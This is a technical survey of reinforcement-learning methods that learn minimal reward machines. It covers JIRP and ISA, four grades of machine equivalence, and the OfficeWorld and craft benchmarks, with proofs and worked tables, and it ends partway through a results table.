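# How often learners of minimal reward machines recover the designer's machine on standard benchmarks

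## Reward machines, the benchmark tasks and four ways to say that a machine was recovered

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent tries actions in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. The textbook setting assumes that the reward depends only on the agent's present situation and latest action, but in many tasks it also depends on what the agent did earlier. For example, an office robot that must bring coffee to a desk should earn its reward there only if it went to the coffee machine first, and nothing about the desk shows whether it did.

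A reward machine is a small finite-state machine that supplies the missing memory. It reads the events an agent meets and outputs a reward at each step. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues introduced the idea in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), and *Reward Machines* (2020), a longer paper by the same group, gives a cleaner definition. The group reasoned that somebody has to program the reward anyway, so the agent may as well see the program and exploit its structure.

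Often, though, nobody has a machine to give the agent. Since 2019, several groups have therefore built algorithms that learn one from the agent's experience, usually by looking for the smallest machine that fits. They test these learners on small grid worlds where a person has written the machine that generates the rewards, so there is a correct answer. It is hard to say how often a learner finds that answer, partly because papers differ in what they compare and partly because two machines can match in at least four senses.

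### The definition

A designer first chooses a finite set P of named events, such as "coffee" or "office". The label of a step is the set of events that are true at that step, which may be empty. A detector called the labelling function, L: S × A × S → 2^P, determines the label from the state the agent left, the action it chose and the state it reached. Here S is the set of environment states, A is the set of actions and 2^P is the set of all subsets of P.

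Toro Icarte and colleagues then define a simple reward machine as a tuple ⟨U, u0, F, δu, δr⟩:

- U is a finite set of machine states and u0, one of them, is the initial state.
- F is a finite set of terminal states, which end the episode.
- δu: U × 2^P → U ∪ F is the transition function. It gives the next machine state for each state and label.
- δr: U × 2^P → ℝ is the reward function. It gives the number paid out for each state and label.

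A simple reward machine is a Mealy machine, a finite-state machine that attaches its outputs to transitions, and each output is a single number. In the general definition, a machine state outputs a reward function over the environment instead, but the office and craft tasks need only the simple form.

At each step, the machine is in some state u and receives a label σ. It outputs the reward δr(u, σ) and moves to state δu(u, σ). The agent chooses its next action based on both the environment state and the machine state. When the two are treated as a single state, the reward again depends only on the present, so standard methods apply. One is Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much each action is worth in each state. Since U is finite, a machine can record that the agent has picked up coffee, but it cannot keep an unlimited count of how many times.

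### The coffee task

The usual first example is set in OfficeWorld, a grid of 12 columns and 9 rows divided by walls into rooms. The agent moves up, down, left or right, and stays where it is if it moves into a wall. Some cells are marked as coffee, mail, an office, decorations that break if the agent steps on them, or one of four places called A, B, C and D. In the coffee task, the agent must reach a coffee cell and then the office without stepping on a decoration. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for everything else.

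Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2020), in *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*, give a four-state machine for it. They call this machine a subgoal automaton, which is closely related to a reward machine and has one state for success and one for failure. Adding a reward of 1 to every edge into the success state turns the automaton into a reward machine.

The states are u0 (no coffee yet), u1 (carrying coffee), uA (success) and uR (failure). From u0, a label with coffee but no office leads to u1, and a label with a decoration but no coffee leads to uR. A label with both coffee and office leads directly from u0 to uA, because the agent picks up and delivers the coffee in one step when the coffee machine is in the office. From u1, any label with office leads to uA, and a label with a decoration but no office leads to uR. Every other label leaves the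 machine in its current state, and no edges lead out of uA or uR. The "but no" conditions keep the machine deterministic by ensuring that no label satisfies two edges out of the same state.

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) includes a short successful walk, which the four-state machine processes as follows.

| Move | Cell reached | Label | Machine state afterwards | Reward |
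|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | (4, 6) | empty | u0 | none yet |
| left | (3, 6) | coffee | u1 | 0 |
| right | (4, 6) | empty | u1 | 0 |
| down | (4, 5) | empty | u1 | 0 |
| down | (4, 4) | office | uA | 1 |

If the agent had gone straight down from its starting cell, it would have reached the same office with the machine still in u0, and the reward would have been 0. The agent also crosses cell (4, 6) twice and has to go left the first time and down the second. Its position is the same on both visits, so it uses the machine state to tell them apart.

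Other researchers define the same task differently. In the original coffee machine, drawn by Toro Icarte and colleagues, no edge runs from u0 straight to success, and the last edge requires office *and no decoration*. When a label contains coffee and office together, the machine of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues therefore gives a reward of 1 at once, while the original gives nothing yet. If the agent carries coffee into a cell that holds both the office and a decoration, the Furelos-Blanco machine gives 1 and the original gives 0. Parac and colleagues also rule out decorations in the coffee condition. These differences do not affect the rewards on the standard map, because each marked cell there carries a single event. However, "the designer's machine" for the coffee task refers to whichever version generated the rewards in a given experiment, and an English description of the task is not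 enough to identify it.

### The office and craft tasks

Toro Icarte and colleagues set four tasks in OfficeWorld: deliver coffee to the office, deliver mail to the office, patrol A, B, C and D, and deliver both coffee and mail. In all four, the agent must not break a decoration. They wrote the machines themselves and published them as code, next to a list of informal descriptions. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues use three tasks on the same grid: coffee, coffee with mail, and a visit to A, B, C and D in order. Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, use a grid of the same size but define four different tasks, and they make movement unreliable, with a 5% chance of slipping into each of two adjacent cells. So two papers that report results "on OfficeWorld" may use different tasks and different machines.

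The craft domain is older. In *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches*, Andreas, Klein and Levine (2016) built a two-dimensional crafting world inspired by Minecraft. The agent gathers raw materials into an inventory and turns them into objects at crafting stations. To reach a gold nugget across water, for example, it must collect wood and iron, make a bridge and then use the bridge. The reward comes only at the end. Each task had a *sketch* rather than a reward machine. The sketch was an ordered list of named subtasks, such as "get wood", which the learner received as a hint.

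Toro Icarte and colleagues later encoded ten of these tasks as reward machines. A sketch forces a total order on its subtasks, but the machines keep only the orderings that the task needs. Some later papers call the domain CraftWorld and others call it Minecraft, although it is a flat grid with a few objects and has little in common with the commercial game.

| Task | Events | Freedom in the order |
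|---|---|---|
| make plank | wood, toolshed | none |
| make stick | wood, workbench | none |
| make cloth | grass, factory | none |
| make rope | grass, toolshed | none |
| make bridge | iron, wood, factory | iron and wood in either order |
| make bed | wood, toolshed, grass, workbench | grass at any time before the workbench |
| make axe | wood, workbench, iron, toolshed | iron at any time before the toolshed |
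| make shears | wood, workbench, iron, workbench | iron at any time before the final workbench |
| get gold | iron, wood, factory, bridge | iron and wood in either order |
| get gem | wood, workbench, iron, toolshed, axe | iron at any time before the toolshed |

Any amount of time may pass and any other event may occur between the listed events. The first four tasks each require one event and then another, and differ only in the names of the events. The bridge is the first task with a more complex machine, which needs one state for "iron only", another for "wood only" and a third for "both". A learner whose agent always happened to pick up the iron first would have no evidence for the "wood only" state.

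Later groups reused the ten machines or wrote their own. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) reused them after repairing six in which one label could trigger two edges at once. Xu and colleagues used a 21 by 21 grid with four tasks, including a bow task that is not among the ten.

### What a minimal learner does

Most of the learners share a loop, which Xu and colleagues describe in a particularly plain form. The agent starts with an initial guess at the machine and uses it as memory while acting in the environment. Each episode yields a trace, which is the sequence of labels and rewards received. The agent keeps its guess as long as the guess predicts the rewards correctly. A trace that contradicts the guess is a counterexample. The learner stores it and looks for a minimal machine, one with the fewest states among all machines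 that reproduce every stored trace. It can do so by checking whether any one-state machine fits, then any two-state machine, and so on until one does, and it can use a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula has a solution, for each check. The agent then resumes with the new machine, and the cycle repeats whenever another counterexample turns up. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues run the same cycle with a logic-programming system and check that each successful trace ends in uA, each failed one in uR, and each unfinished one in neither.

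If the events and rewards are noise-free, the designer's machine fits every trace, so a truly minimal learner never returns a machine with more states than the designer used. Its typical error is to return too few, which happens when the traces so far can be explained without distinguishing two stages of the task. The loop also corrects the machine only on sequences that the agent has produced, so learned edges that no trace has tested may lead to any state.

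### Four grades of recovery

H is the machine that a learner returns, and D is the designer's machine. H(λ) and D(λ) are the reward sequences they output on a label sequence λ.

The strictest claim is that H and D have the *same structure*, meaning they are identical except possibly for the names of their states. That is, some one-to-one pairing of their states matches the initial states and preserves every transition and reward.

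The next claim is that the two machines are *fully equivalent*, which means that H(λ) = D(λ) for every possible sequence of labels. Hsiung and colleagues call this exact equivalence. Machines with different structures can be fully equivalent. In the coffee task, for example, merging uA and uR into a single terminal state reduces the machine from four states to three. The edges into the merged state still give a reward of 1 for a delivery and 0 for a broken decoration, so every label sequence gets the same reward as before. (A learner in the style of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues could not merge these states, because it must also label the outcome of an episode.) By a standard theorem of automata theory, two fully equivalent machines that each have as few states as possible are the same up to renaming, so the two grades differ only when at least one machine has more states than it needs. Hand-written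 machines sometimes do, and Hsiung and colleagues deliberately left terminal states unmerged to stay consistent with the original code.

The third grade is weaker. H and D are *equivalent on attainable sequences* if they agree on every label sequence that some behaviour in the given environment can produce. Xu and colleagues define a label sequence as attainable if it comes from a trajectory in which every step has a probability above zero. They also note that several machines can encode the same rewards in one environment and differ only on sequences it cannot produce. For example, the two published coffee machines disagree on a cell with both coffee and office, so they are not fully equivalent, but the standard map has no such cell. Restricting the comparison to attainable sequences can exclude most labels. Eight events allow 2^8 = 256 labels, while a map with at most one event per cell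 produces no more than nine, counting the empty one. Full equivalence therefore covers many sequences that no experiment on that map could test. Agreement on attainable sequences is specific to one map and may not hold on another.

The loosest grade is that H is *sufficient for the policy*, meaning that an agent that uses H as its memory can still behave optimally, whatever errors H contains. For example, suppose the agent is at one end of a corridor one cell wide, the office is at the other end and the coffee machine is in between. A learned machine that omits u1 and gives a reward of 1 on arrival at the office has a missed stage, a step of the task that has its own state in the designer's machine and none in the learned one. The two machines still agree on everything attainable, because the agent cannot reach the office without passing the coffee. If a longer side passage bypasses the coffee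 machine, an agent that takes it arrives without coffee. The designer's machine then gives 0 and the learned one gives 1, so the learned machine no longer meets the third grade. It remains sufficient for the policy, because the best plan is still to walk straight down the corridor, which requires no memory. An agent that settles early on this route may never produce the counterexample that would correct the machine. On the OfficeWorld map, the same machine is not sufficient for the policy, because the agent cannot distinguish the first visit to cell (4, 6) from the second in the walk in the table above.

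Each grade implies the ones below it but none of those above it. The last implication holds because, if H outputs the correct reward on every attainable sequence, the environment state and the state of H together determine the reward, so standard learning over pairs of these states can reach an optimal policy.

Published results do not always fit a single grade. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) inferred machines for small coffee worlds and found the correct one for the basic version. In a second version, strong coffee is worth 2 at the office and weak coffee 1, and the learned machine has one wrong edge. When an agent carrying strong coffee hits a decoration, the machine moves to the weak-coffee state instead of ending the task. They describe this machine as "almost exactly correct", but it fails the two strictest grades.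 It passes the third only if the agent cannot keep moving after the breakage, because otherwise the agent can reach the office and expose the error. An agent that uses the machine only as memory loses nothing, since no true reward is left to collect after a breakage.

### What a rate of recovery has to state

A percentage of machines recovered means little unless the reader knows which grade it refers to. If a learner returns the three-state coffee machine in every run and the original has four states, its recovery rate is 0% for same structure and 100% for full equivalence. Learning curves, the most common kind of result in this literature, don't show which grades a learner meets either. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues report that agents with learned automata end up with an average reward comparable to that of agents with handcrafted ones, which is good evidence for the loosest grade but little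 evidence for the other three.

The number of runs matters because exploration is random, and an unlucky agent may never encounter the trace that separates two stages. A single machine printed in a paper shows only that recovery can happen. At the 95% confidence level, ten successes in ten runs are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%, while a hundred successes in a hundred runs lower that limit to roughly 3%.

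The number of distinct tasks also matters. Plank, stick, cloth and rope share one machine under different names, as do the coffee and mail deliveries in OfficeWorld, so success on all six is weaker evidence than success on six different machines. An average can also hide a task that never works. If a learner always recovers the machines for nine tasks and never recovers the tenth, its average is 90%. Hsiung and colleagues come closest to what is needed, with 14 tasks and 100 runs for each machine. They report a probability of "isomorphism", the name of the strictest grade, but they measure the share of learned machines that classify every sequence in a test set correctly, which is a sampled check of full equivalence.

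## Joint inference of machines and policies: a different machine that agrees on everything attainable

Xu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their algorithm JIRP (joint inference of reward machines and policies) eventually learns a machine equivalent to the designer's on attainable sequences. But their experiments use a faster inference method that the proof does not cover, and several of the machines printed in the paper look wrong in ways the proof would have ruled out.

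### The loop in detail

JIRP keeps a hypothesis machine H, a set X of stored counterexamples, and one table of action values for each state of H. During an episode, the agent reads the table for its current machine state and usually takes the action with the highest value, but occasionally picks one at random. After each step it updates every table, so it learns about all stages of the task at once. It can do this because H gives the next state and the reward for any machine state and label. The agent uses the observed reward to update the table for its current machine state and the rewards H predicts to update the others, so a wrong machine puts wrong values into those other tables.

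After each counterexample, JIRP relearns H from X, which contains only counterexamples, and resets the tables. JIRP does not record a trace that the current machine predicts correctly, so a later machine may get it wrong, and JIRP detects the error only if the agent produces that trace again.

The inference step takes the most computation. Deciding whether some machine with at most k states fits a given sample is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. The exact version of JIRP uses a SAT solver for this problem, and the solution specifies the machine's edges.

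### The guarantee and its proof

Let |M| be the number of environment states and |D| the number of states in the designer's machine D. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, JIRP eventually settles on a machine equivalent to D on attainable sequences, provided that it always infers a minimal machine and that episodes last at least 2^(|M|+1) × (|D|+1) − 1 steps. The policy then converges to an optimal one.

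The proof follows the sequence of hypotheses, one for each update of X:

1. D generated the rewards, so D fits every sample. A minimal machine for the same sample therefore has at most |D| states.
2. A larger sample can only rule machines out, so the hypotheses never shrink.
3. Each hypothesis reproduces every stored trace, including the ones that earlier hypotheses got wrong. No hypothesis can therefore return once a counterexample has refuted it.
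4. Only finitely many machines have |D| states or fewer, so the hypotheses must stop changing at some point. (The outputs have to come from a finite set for this to hold, such as the rewards that D pays.)
5. Suppose the last hypothesis still disagreed with D on some attainable sequence. Then the two would also disagree on one short enough to fit into an episode. Because the agent sometimes acts at random, it would eventually produce that sequence, and the resulting counterexample would force a change. That contradicts step 4.

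Step 1 is the familiar limit on the size of a minimal machine, and the same reasoning gives a slightly stronger limit. Any machine equivalent to D on attainable sequences also fits every trace, so the learned machine can be no larger than the smallest such machine. An exact learner can therefore return a machine with fewer states than D without being wrong about the environment. If a learned machine has more states than D, either the learner was not exactly minimal or the traces contained errors.

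The paper sometimes describes the result as convergence to "the" reward machine that encodes the rewards. This wording assumes, for simplicity, that only one such machine exists. The proof requires error-free labels and rewards. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments with Partially Known Semantics* (Verginis, Koprulu, Chinchali and colleagues, 2022) addresses uncertain labels, and a separate extension of JIRP handles noisy rewards.

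### Why equal size does not fix the machine

A learner that finds the right number of states may still return the wrong edges. One example is the three-state coffee machine, in which success and failure share one end state. The standard map never produces a label with both coffee and office, so no trace shows where that label leads from u0 or from u1. Each of these two edges can lead to any of the three states, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 possible machines.

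All nine machines have three states and reproduce every trace the agent could ever produce, so they are equally minimal. No renaming of states turns one machine into another, because the edges with evidence fix the role of each state. The count of nine assumes that the rewards on the two unseen edges are known. If each could be 0 or 1, there would be 36 machines.

In general, if a machine has n states and k unseen state-label pairs, n^k machines give the same rewards. On the standard office map, 247 of the 256 possible labels never occur. A machine with three states, two of them non-final, therefore has 494 unseen pairs, so 3^494 machines, or about 5 × 10^235, give the same rewards. The one a SAT solver returns depends on how the solver searches, not on the task.

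More exploration does not help, since the missing labels cannot occur on that map. Even with unlimited experience, an exact learner could score close to 0% on recovering the same structure if the test included all 256 labels. It would do far better if the test covered only the nine labels that occur, or if the learner and the designer followed the same convention for unseen labels, such as staying in the current state. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) work from an optimal policy instead of reward traces and also characterise an equivalence class of machines. Learning a different but equivalent machine does no harm on the original map.

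Possible pairs that the agent has not yet tried create ties in the same way, and these ties are dangerous even on the original map. JIRP guarantees that the agent eventually tries every sequence needed to break them if its episodes are long enough.

### How long an episode has to be

OfficeWorld has 108 cells, so for a four-state machine the theorem requires episodes of 2^109 × 5 − 1 steps, or about 3.2 × 10^33. Xu and colleagues used episodes of 1,000 steps.

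The number is so large because the proof bounds the shortest disagreement between H and D using a deterministic automaton that can have up to 2^|M| states. This automaton is built from the environment and accepts exactly the attainable label sequences. The proof runs it alongside each machine, written as an automaton with one extra state for rejected rewards. By a standard theorem, if two automata with p and q states differ, they differ on some sequence of at most p + q − 1 symbols. Since |H| ≤ |D|, this gives the length in the theorem.

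A simpler argument, which the paper does not use, gives a far smaller bound. As an agent moves towards the first step at which H and D output different rewards, each moment corresponds to a triple of environment state, state of H and state of D. If a triple occurs twice, the agent could have skipped the steps in between and still reached the disagreement. The shortest route therefore never repeats a triple and takes at most |M| × |H| × |D| steps. For OfficeWorld and a four-state machine, that is at most 108 × 4 × 4 = 1,728.

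So the episodes in the experiments were much closer to a sufficient length than the theorem's bound implies. In OfficeWorld, the simpler bound is 972 steps for a three-state machine, just under the 1,000 used, and 2,700 for a five-state machine. In the Minecraft-style grid, which has 441 cells, the bound is 3,969 steps for three states and 11,025 for five, but episodes lasted only 400. These bounds are worst cases, and most real disagreements probably appear in far fewer steps.

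Neither bound limits how many episodes the agent needs. The guarantee holds in the limit, and a sequence that requires many unlikely random choices may take far longer to appear than any experiment lasts.

### The inference method in the experiments

Exact inference scales badly, so Xu and colleagues ran their experiments with a variant of RPNI (Regular Positive Negative Inference), an older algorithm that builds an automaton by merging states. RPNI first arranges the stored traces in a tree with a separate state for every prefix. This tree reproduces the sample perfectly but is undefined on all other traces. RPNI then tries to merge states, one pair at a time. It keeps a merge if the machine still fits the sample and undoes it otherwise. When no merge is left to try, the variant sends every missing edge to a sink, a state the machine cannot leave.

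A toy sample has two traces. In one, the agent meets coffee and then the office, with rewards 0 and 1. In the other, it meets the office at once and gets 0. The tree has four states: the start, "coffee", "coffee, office" and "office". Merging "coffee" with the start fails, because reaching the office from that state would then have to give both 0 and 1. The other two states have no outgoing edges, so both can merge with the start, leaving two states. No trace shows a second coffee after the first, so that edge goes to the sink, which becomes a third state. An exact learner would have sent the edge to one of the two existing states and returned a machine with only two.

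RPNI runs in polynomial time, but it commits to each successful merge without knowing whether a different one would have led to a smaller machine. The size bound therefore no longer applies, and step 4 of the proof fails because the hypotheses can keep growing. If they did stop changing, and the episodes were long enough, step 5 would still show that the last machine was correct on everything attainable, but RPNI does not guarantee that they stop. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee fails for this version and add that the policies usually become optimal anyway. Their other two shortcuts preserve the guarantee. One waits for a batch of episodes before relearning, and the other carries action values over between machine states that behave identically.

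### The driving task

In the first experiment, a simulated car drives from A to B through a residential area. At an intersection, a car on a horizontal (priority) road must not stop, and a car on a vertical (ordinary) road must stop for exactly one time unit. The car gets a reward of 1 for reaching B without breaking these rules.

Xu and colleagues give the designer's machine for this task, which has five states: on a priority road, on an ordinary road, stopped on an ordinary road, rule broken, and arrived. They also give the machine JIRP had at the end of "one typical run", which has four states. They report that the two differ but "are equivalent on all attainable label sequences". They say this equivalence can be shown, but they don't give the steps. This is the paper's only comparison of a learned machine with a hand-written one.

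The missing state is explained by the two end states (rule broken and arrived), which can merge without changing any reward, as in the coffee task. Merging them leaves a fully equivalent machine with four states.

The two machines differ in their edges. When the car stops at an intersection, the designer's machine checks only that it has stopped, while the learned machine has separate edges for stopping on a priority road and on an ordinary one. A car that stops on a priority road stays on that road, so it can never produce the label for a stop on an ordinary road. The learned machine can therefore move to any state on that label without changing any reward the car could receive. If the equivalence holds as reported, this run reached the grade that the theorem guarantees, even though the theorem did not apply to it.

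### Eight office and Minecraft machines

For each remaining task, the paper gives one learned machine and no hand-written one. The table below therefore compares each learned machine with the smallest machine that fits the task's English description. These comparisons are not from the paper. State counts include the final state.

| Task | Events in order | States needed | States learned | Difference |
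|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | coffee, office | 3 | 3 | none |
| mail | mail, office | 3 | 3 | none |
| office round | office, coffee, office, mail | 5 | 5 | separate edge for "a or d" |
| two deliveries | coffee, office, coffee, front desk | 5 | 6 | one state too many |
| plank | wood, toolshed | 3 | 4 | failure and success not merged |
| stick | wood, workbench | 3 | 3 | none |
| bow | workbench, wood, workbench, factory | 5 | 5 | extra edges for "workbench or factory" and "toolshed" |
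| bridge | wood, iron, wood, factory | 5 | 5 | extra edges for "workbench or toolshed" and "workbench" |

The descriptions leave some room for interpretation. In the mail task, the agent is told to get mail and then deliver "the coffee". The learned machine requires mail and then the office, which is presumably what the designers meant. Two of the Minecraft tasks share a name with the versions by Toro Icarte and colleagues but have different rules. Here, using the toolshed before collecting wood ruins the plank, and the bridge needs wood, iron and wood again in that order. Full equivalence also depends on labels with several events, but the printed edges mostly name single events, so they are not enough to establish it.

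The coffee, mail and stick machines differ only in their event names and have the same structure as the obvious hand-written ones. The plank machine is also correct, but it has one more state than necessary because it has separate states for failure and success, as many designers would choose. An exact minimal learner would have merged those two states.

The two-deliveries machine shows more clearly what RPNI does. Five states are enough for the description, but the learned machine has six, which exact inference would have ruled out. It also has two edges that give a reward of 1 for reaching the front desk. A deterministic machine has only one edge per label out of each state, so these edges start from two different states, although the task has only one stage at which reaching the front desk should be rewarded. The extra state may duplicate that stage, or it may give the reward at the wrong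 time.

The office-round, bow and bridge machines have the right number of states, but their extra edges suggest that they don't match the designer's machines. In the bridge task, an agent that has its first piece of wood should only be waiting for iron, so a hand-written machine would have an edge for iron and a self-loop for all other events. The learned machine appears to have three edges at this stage: one for iron, one for "wood or factory" and one for "workbench or toolshed". If the last two led to the same state with the same reward, a single edge would be enough. So a visit to the workbench or the toolshed probably changes the machine's record of progress, although it changes nothing in the task.

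The task needs five states that all behave differently, so by the theorem on minimal machines, a five-state machine that is right on every sequence of single events must be the hand-written chain with its states renamed. A five-state machine with such an extra edge to another state therefore gets some sequence wrong. On an open map, the agent can visit the marked places in any order, so it can produce that sequence if the episode lasts long enough. In that case, these three machines don't match the designers' machines even on attainable sequences, as a machine from exact JIRP would. This conclusion would change if the designers' machines treated the extra events specially, which the phrase "in the listed order" in the bow and bridge descriptions might allow.

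It is unsurprising that errors like these survive, since a wrong edge produces a counterexample only if the agent makes the detour and then continues until the predicted and real rewards differ. In the bridge task, this may mean finishing the bridge within the same 400 steps. An agent that already knows a good route seldom makes such detours.

### Learning curves and the published version

The paper's main evidence is about policies. Xu and colleagues ran each task ten times and compared JIRP with two baselines. One is ordinary Q-learning with a memory of which events the agent has encountered so far. The other is a hierarchical learner, in which a top-level controller picks an event to aim for and neural networks choose the moves.

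| Setting | Steps per episode | JIRP reaches an optimal policy within | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| driving | 100 | 100,000 steps | near zero for up to 2 million steps |
| office, average of four tasks | 1,000 | 150,000 steps | 60% of the optimum within 200,000 steps |
| Minecraft, average of four tasks | 400 | 400,000 steps | 50% of the optimum within 600,000 steps |

These results are good evidence that JIRP's learned machines, including those with suspicious edges, kept enough of the order of events for the agent to act well. The Q-learning baseline also has some memory, but it records only whether an event has happened. In the office round, its record is the same before and after the second visit to the office, when the agent has to change its destination from office to mail.

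The paper gives no recovery rate. Nine tasks with ten runs each must have produced 90 machines, but the paper prints only nine and states how typical the machine is only for the driving task. It is unclear whether the other nine runs of the coffee task ended with the same three states, or whether the sixth state in the two-deliveries task was a rare accident.

In the abstract of their 2019 preprint, Xu and colleagues made convergence conditional on minimal inference and sufficiently long episodes. They dropped both conditions from the abstract of the version published at the planning conference ICAPS in 2020. They promise an optimal policy in both abstracts but do not mention recovering the machine in either. On their conference poster, they compare JIRP with three baselines instead of two and add an office task in which the agent takes mail to the office and then goes to the front desk.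 The machine-by-machine comparison above applies to the 2019 tasks.

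## Subgoal automata learned by logic programming in OfficeWorld and CraftWorld

ISA (Induction of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning) follows a loop much like JIRP's, but it keeps the exact search for a smallest automaton that Xu and colleagues gave up in their experiments. Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues tested ISA on three office tasks in their 2019 paper of the same name. The longer journal paper by Furelos-Blanco and colleagues adds ten craft tasks and many variations of the settings.

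Neither paper checks whether a learned automaton has the same structure as the hand-written one or is equivalent to it. Both judge the automata by the rewards earned by the agents that use them. The journal paper also reports how many traces ISA had to store, which is indirect evidence about the automata. For the hardest craft task, these counts imply that most of the finished runs produced automata with too few states.

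### Sorting traces by outcome

JIRP compares sequences of rewards, whereas ISA uses only whether an episode has succeeded, failed or done neither. A goal trace ends in success, a dead-end trace ends in failure, and an incomplete trace comes from an episode that is still running or ran out of time. The automaton must finish a goal trace in uA, a dead-end trace in uR and an incomplete trace in neither. ISA checks this after every step, so it immediately detects when the automaton enters uA too early. In tasks that give a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, an automaton that passes this check on every attainable trace also gives the correct rewards on every attainable sequence.

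After each counterexample, ISA calls ILASP, a system that searches for a logic program that explains a set of examples. ISA supplies general rules for how any automaton processes a trace, so ILASP only has to find the edges. It defines each edge with a fact that connects two states and any rules that block the edge when a given event is present or absent. An edge labelled "coffee and not office" therefore takes one fact and two blocking rules. If the current state has no unblocked outgoing edge, the automaton stays in that state.

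Two conditions limit the search. The user sets κ, the maximum number of edges from one state to another. With κ = 1, an edge can carry a condition such as "coffee and not office", but "coffee or mail" is ruled out because it would need two edges. Also, when two edges lead from the same state to different states, one must require an event that the other forbids.

### The coffee task, trace by trace

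The table uses a simplified, invented run on the coffee task to show how each new trace changes the automaton. It leaves out the "but not" parts of the conditions.

| New trace | Outcome | State the automaton reached | Edges after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| decoration | dead end | u0 | none yet, because ISA waits for a first success |
| coffee, then office | goal | u0 | u0 to uA on office; u0 to uR on decoration |
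| office | incomplete | uA | u0 to uA on coffee; u0 to uR on decoration |
| coffee | incomplete | uA | u0 to u1 on coffee; u1 to uA on office; u0 to uR on decoration |
| coffee, then decoration | dead end | u1 | the same, plus u1 to uR on decoration |
| coffee and office in one cell | goal | u1 | the same, plus u0 to uA on coffee with office |

The automaton gains its missing stage in the round shown in the fourth row. Before this round, it has three states, and picking up coffee counts as success. When the agent picks up coffee, the automaton moves to uA, but the episode continues. ISA then stores the trace as incomplete, stops the episode and runs ILASP to search for another three-state automaton.

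No automaton with only u0 and the end states fits the traces. Coffee alone and office alone are both incomplete traces, so neither event may lead from u0 to an end state. The automaton would therefore still be in u0 after the coffee, and the goal trace would need office to lead from u0 to uA, which the office trace forbids. ISA adds a state, u1, and runs ILASP again, which now finds a solution. The agent then resets some or all of its action values, depending on the learning method, and resumes with the new automaton.

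These six traces determine the four-state coffee automaton except for one detail of its conditions. ISA stored a similar number in the experiments, averaging 6.6 traces per run in the conference paper, 8.7 in the journal paper, and 6.4 when it received only the three events that matter for the task. Most of the extra traces probably ruled out irrelevant events, such as the agent passing mail on its way.

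### States first, then literals

ISA minimises the number of states in the usual way, adding one only when ILASP finds that no automaton with the current number of states fits. With that number fixed, ILASP minimises the length of the program. *The ILASP System for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs* (Law, Russo and Broda, 2020) defines the best program as the one with the fewest literals (the individual conditions and conclusions in its rules). According to *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2020), many systems of this kind aim for the smallest program, but most do not guarantee that they find it. *Inductive general game playing* (2019) points out that ILASP does guarantee this.

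The second step gives the automaton few edges and short conditions. ILASP keeps a condition only if the stored traces or the rule about exclusive edges require it.

Parac and colleagues put "coffee and not decoration" on the first edge of their coffee machine. In the automaton at the end of the table, three edges leave u0. The edge to u1 requires "coffee and not office", and the edge to uA requires "coffee and office". The condition on the edge to uR must be mutually exclusive with both. "Decoration and not coffee" meets this requirement, for a total of six conditions on the three edges. Adding "not decoration" to both coffee edges would also work, but the total would be seven. ILASP therefore returns the first option, which leaves "not decoration" off the coffee edges.

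The two versions differ only on a cell that holds both coffee and a decoration. The program that generates the random office grids never puts a decoration in a cell with another event, so the shorter automaton is equivalent to the longer one on attainable sequences.

At u1, ILASP can return either of two solutions with three conditions each: "office" paired with "decoration and not office", or "office and not decoration" paired with "decoration". The hand-written automaton of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues uses the first pair, while the second includes the last edge of the original machine by Toro Icarte and colleagues. The pairs differ on a cell with both an office and a decoration, but no grid contains one, so no trace can distinguish them. An exact learner may return either pair, and its score for same structure or full equivalence would depend on which one the designer wrote.

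Short conditions are still a large advantage on labels the agent never sees. In the representation used for JIRP, an unseen label can lead to any state. In ISA, an edge with the condition "office" applies to every label that contains office, and a label that opens no edge leaves the state unchanged. The random office grids can produce about 25 of the 256 possible labels. ILASP's short conditions handle the rest roughly as hand-written conditions would, so ISA has a realistic chance of full equivalence.

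The learned automaton is minimal only among those the search allows. In one extra task, the agent must take either coffee or mail to the office. The smallest automaton for this task has four states if two edges are allowed from one state to another (κ = 2), but five if only one is allowed (κ = 1), because a single edge cannot express "or". An exact learner can return a machine with more states than the designer's if the designer's machine violates one of the search limits.

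Furelos-Blanco and colleagues prove that ISA relearns only a finite number of times if the target automaton is within these limits. Their argument matches steps 3 and 4 of the proof for JIRP. Unlike Xu and colleagues, they do not derive an episode length sufficient to expose every error.

### Results on thirteen tasks

In the journal paper, each task had 20 runs. In each run, an agent moved in turn through 50 random office grids or 100 random craft grids, for 10,000 episodes of at most 250 steps. The craft grids measure 39 by 39 cells, have no walls and hold at most one event per cell. The craft tasks have no failure condition, so their automata have no rejecting state (uR).

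Each ILASP call had a two-hour limit. The main experiments used κ = 1 and did not allow cycles or edges with only negative conditions. ISA compressed the traces by removing empty labels and immediate repeats.

In the table below, a route is a distinct path from the start to success in the hand-written automaton. The route counts follow from the task definitions, and the other figures come from the paper. Trace counts and times are averages over runs that did not time out, and each run's time is the total for all its ILASP calls.

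| Task | States needed | Routes | Goal traces stored | All traces stored | Learning time (s) | Runs timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 4 | 2 | 2.4 | 8.7 | 0.4 | 0 |
| coffee and mail | 6 | up to 6 | 3.9 | 29.0 | 18.9 | 0 |
| visit A, B, C, D | 6 | 1 | 1.6 | 54.9 | 163.2 | 0 |
| plank | 3 | 1 | 1.4 | 4.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| stick | 3 | 1 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
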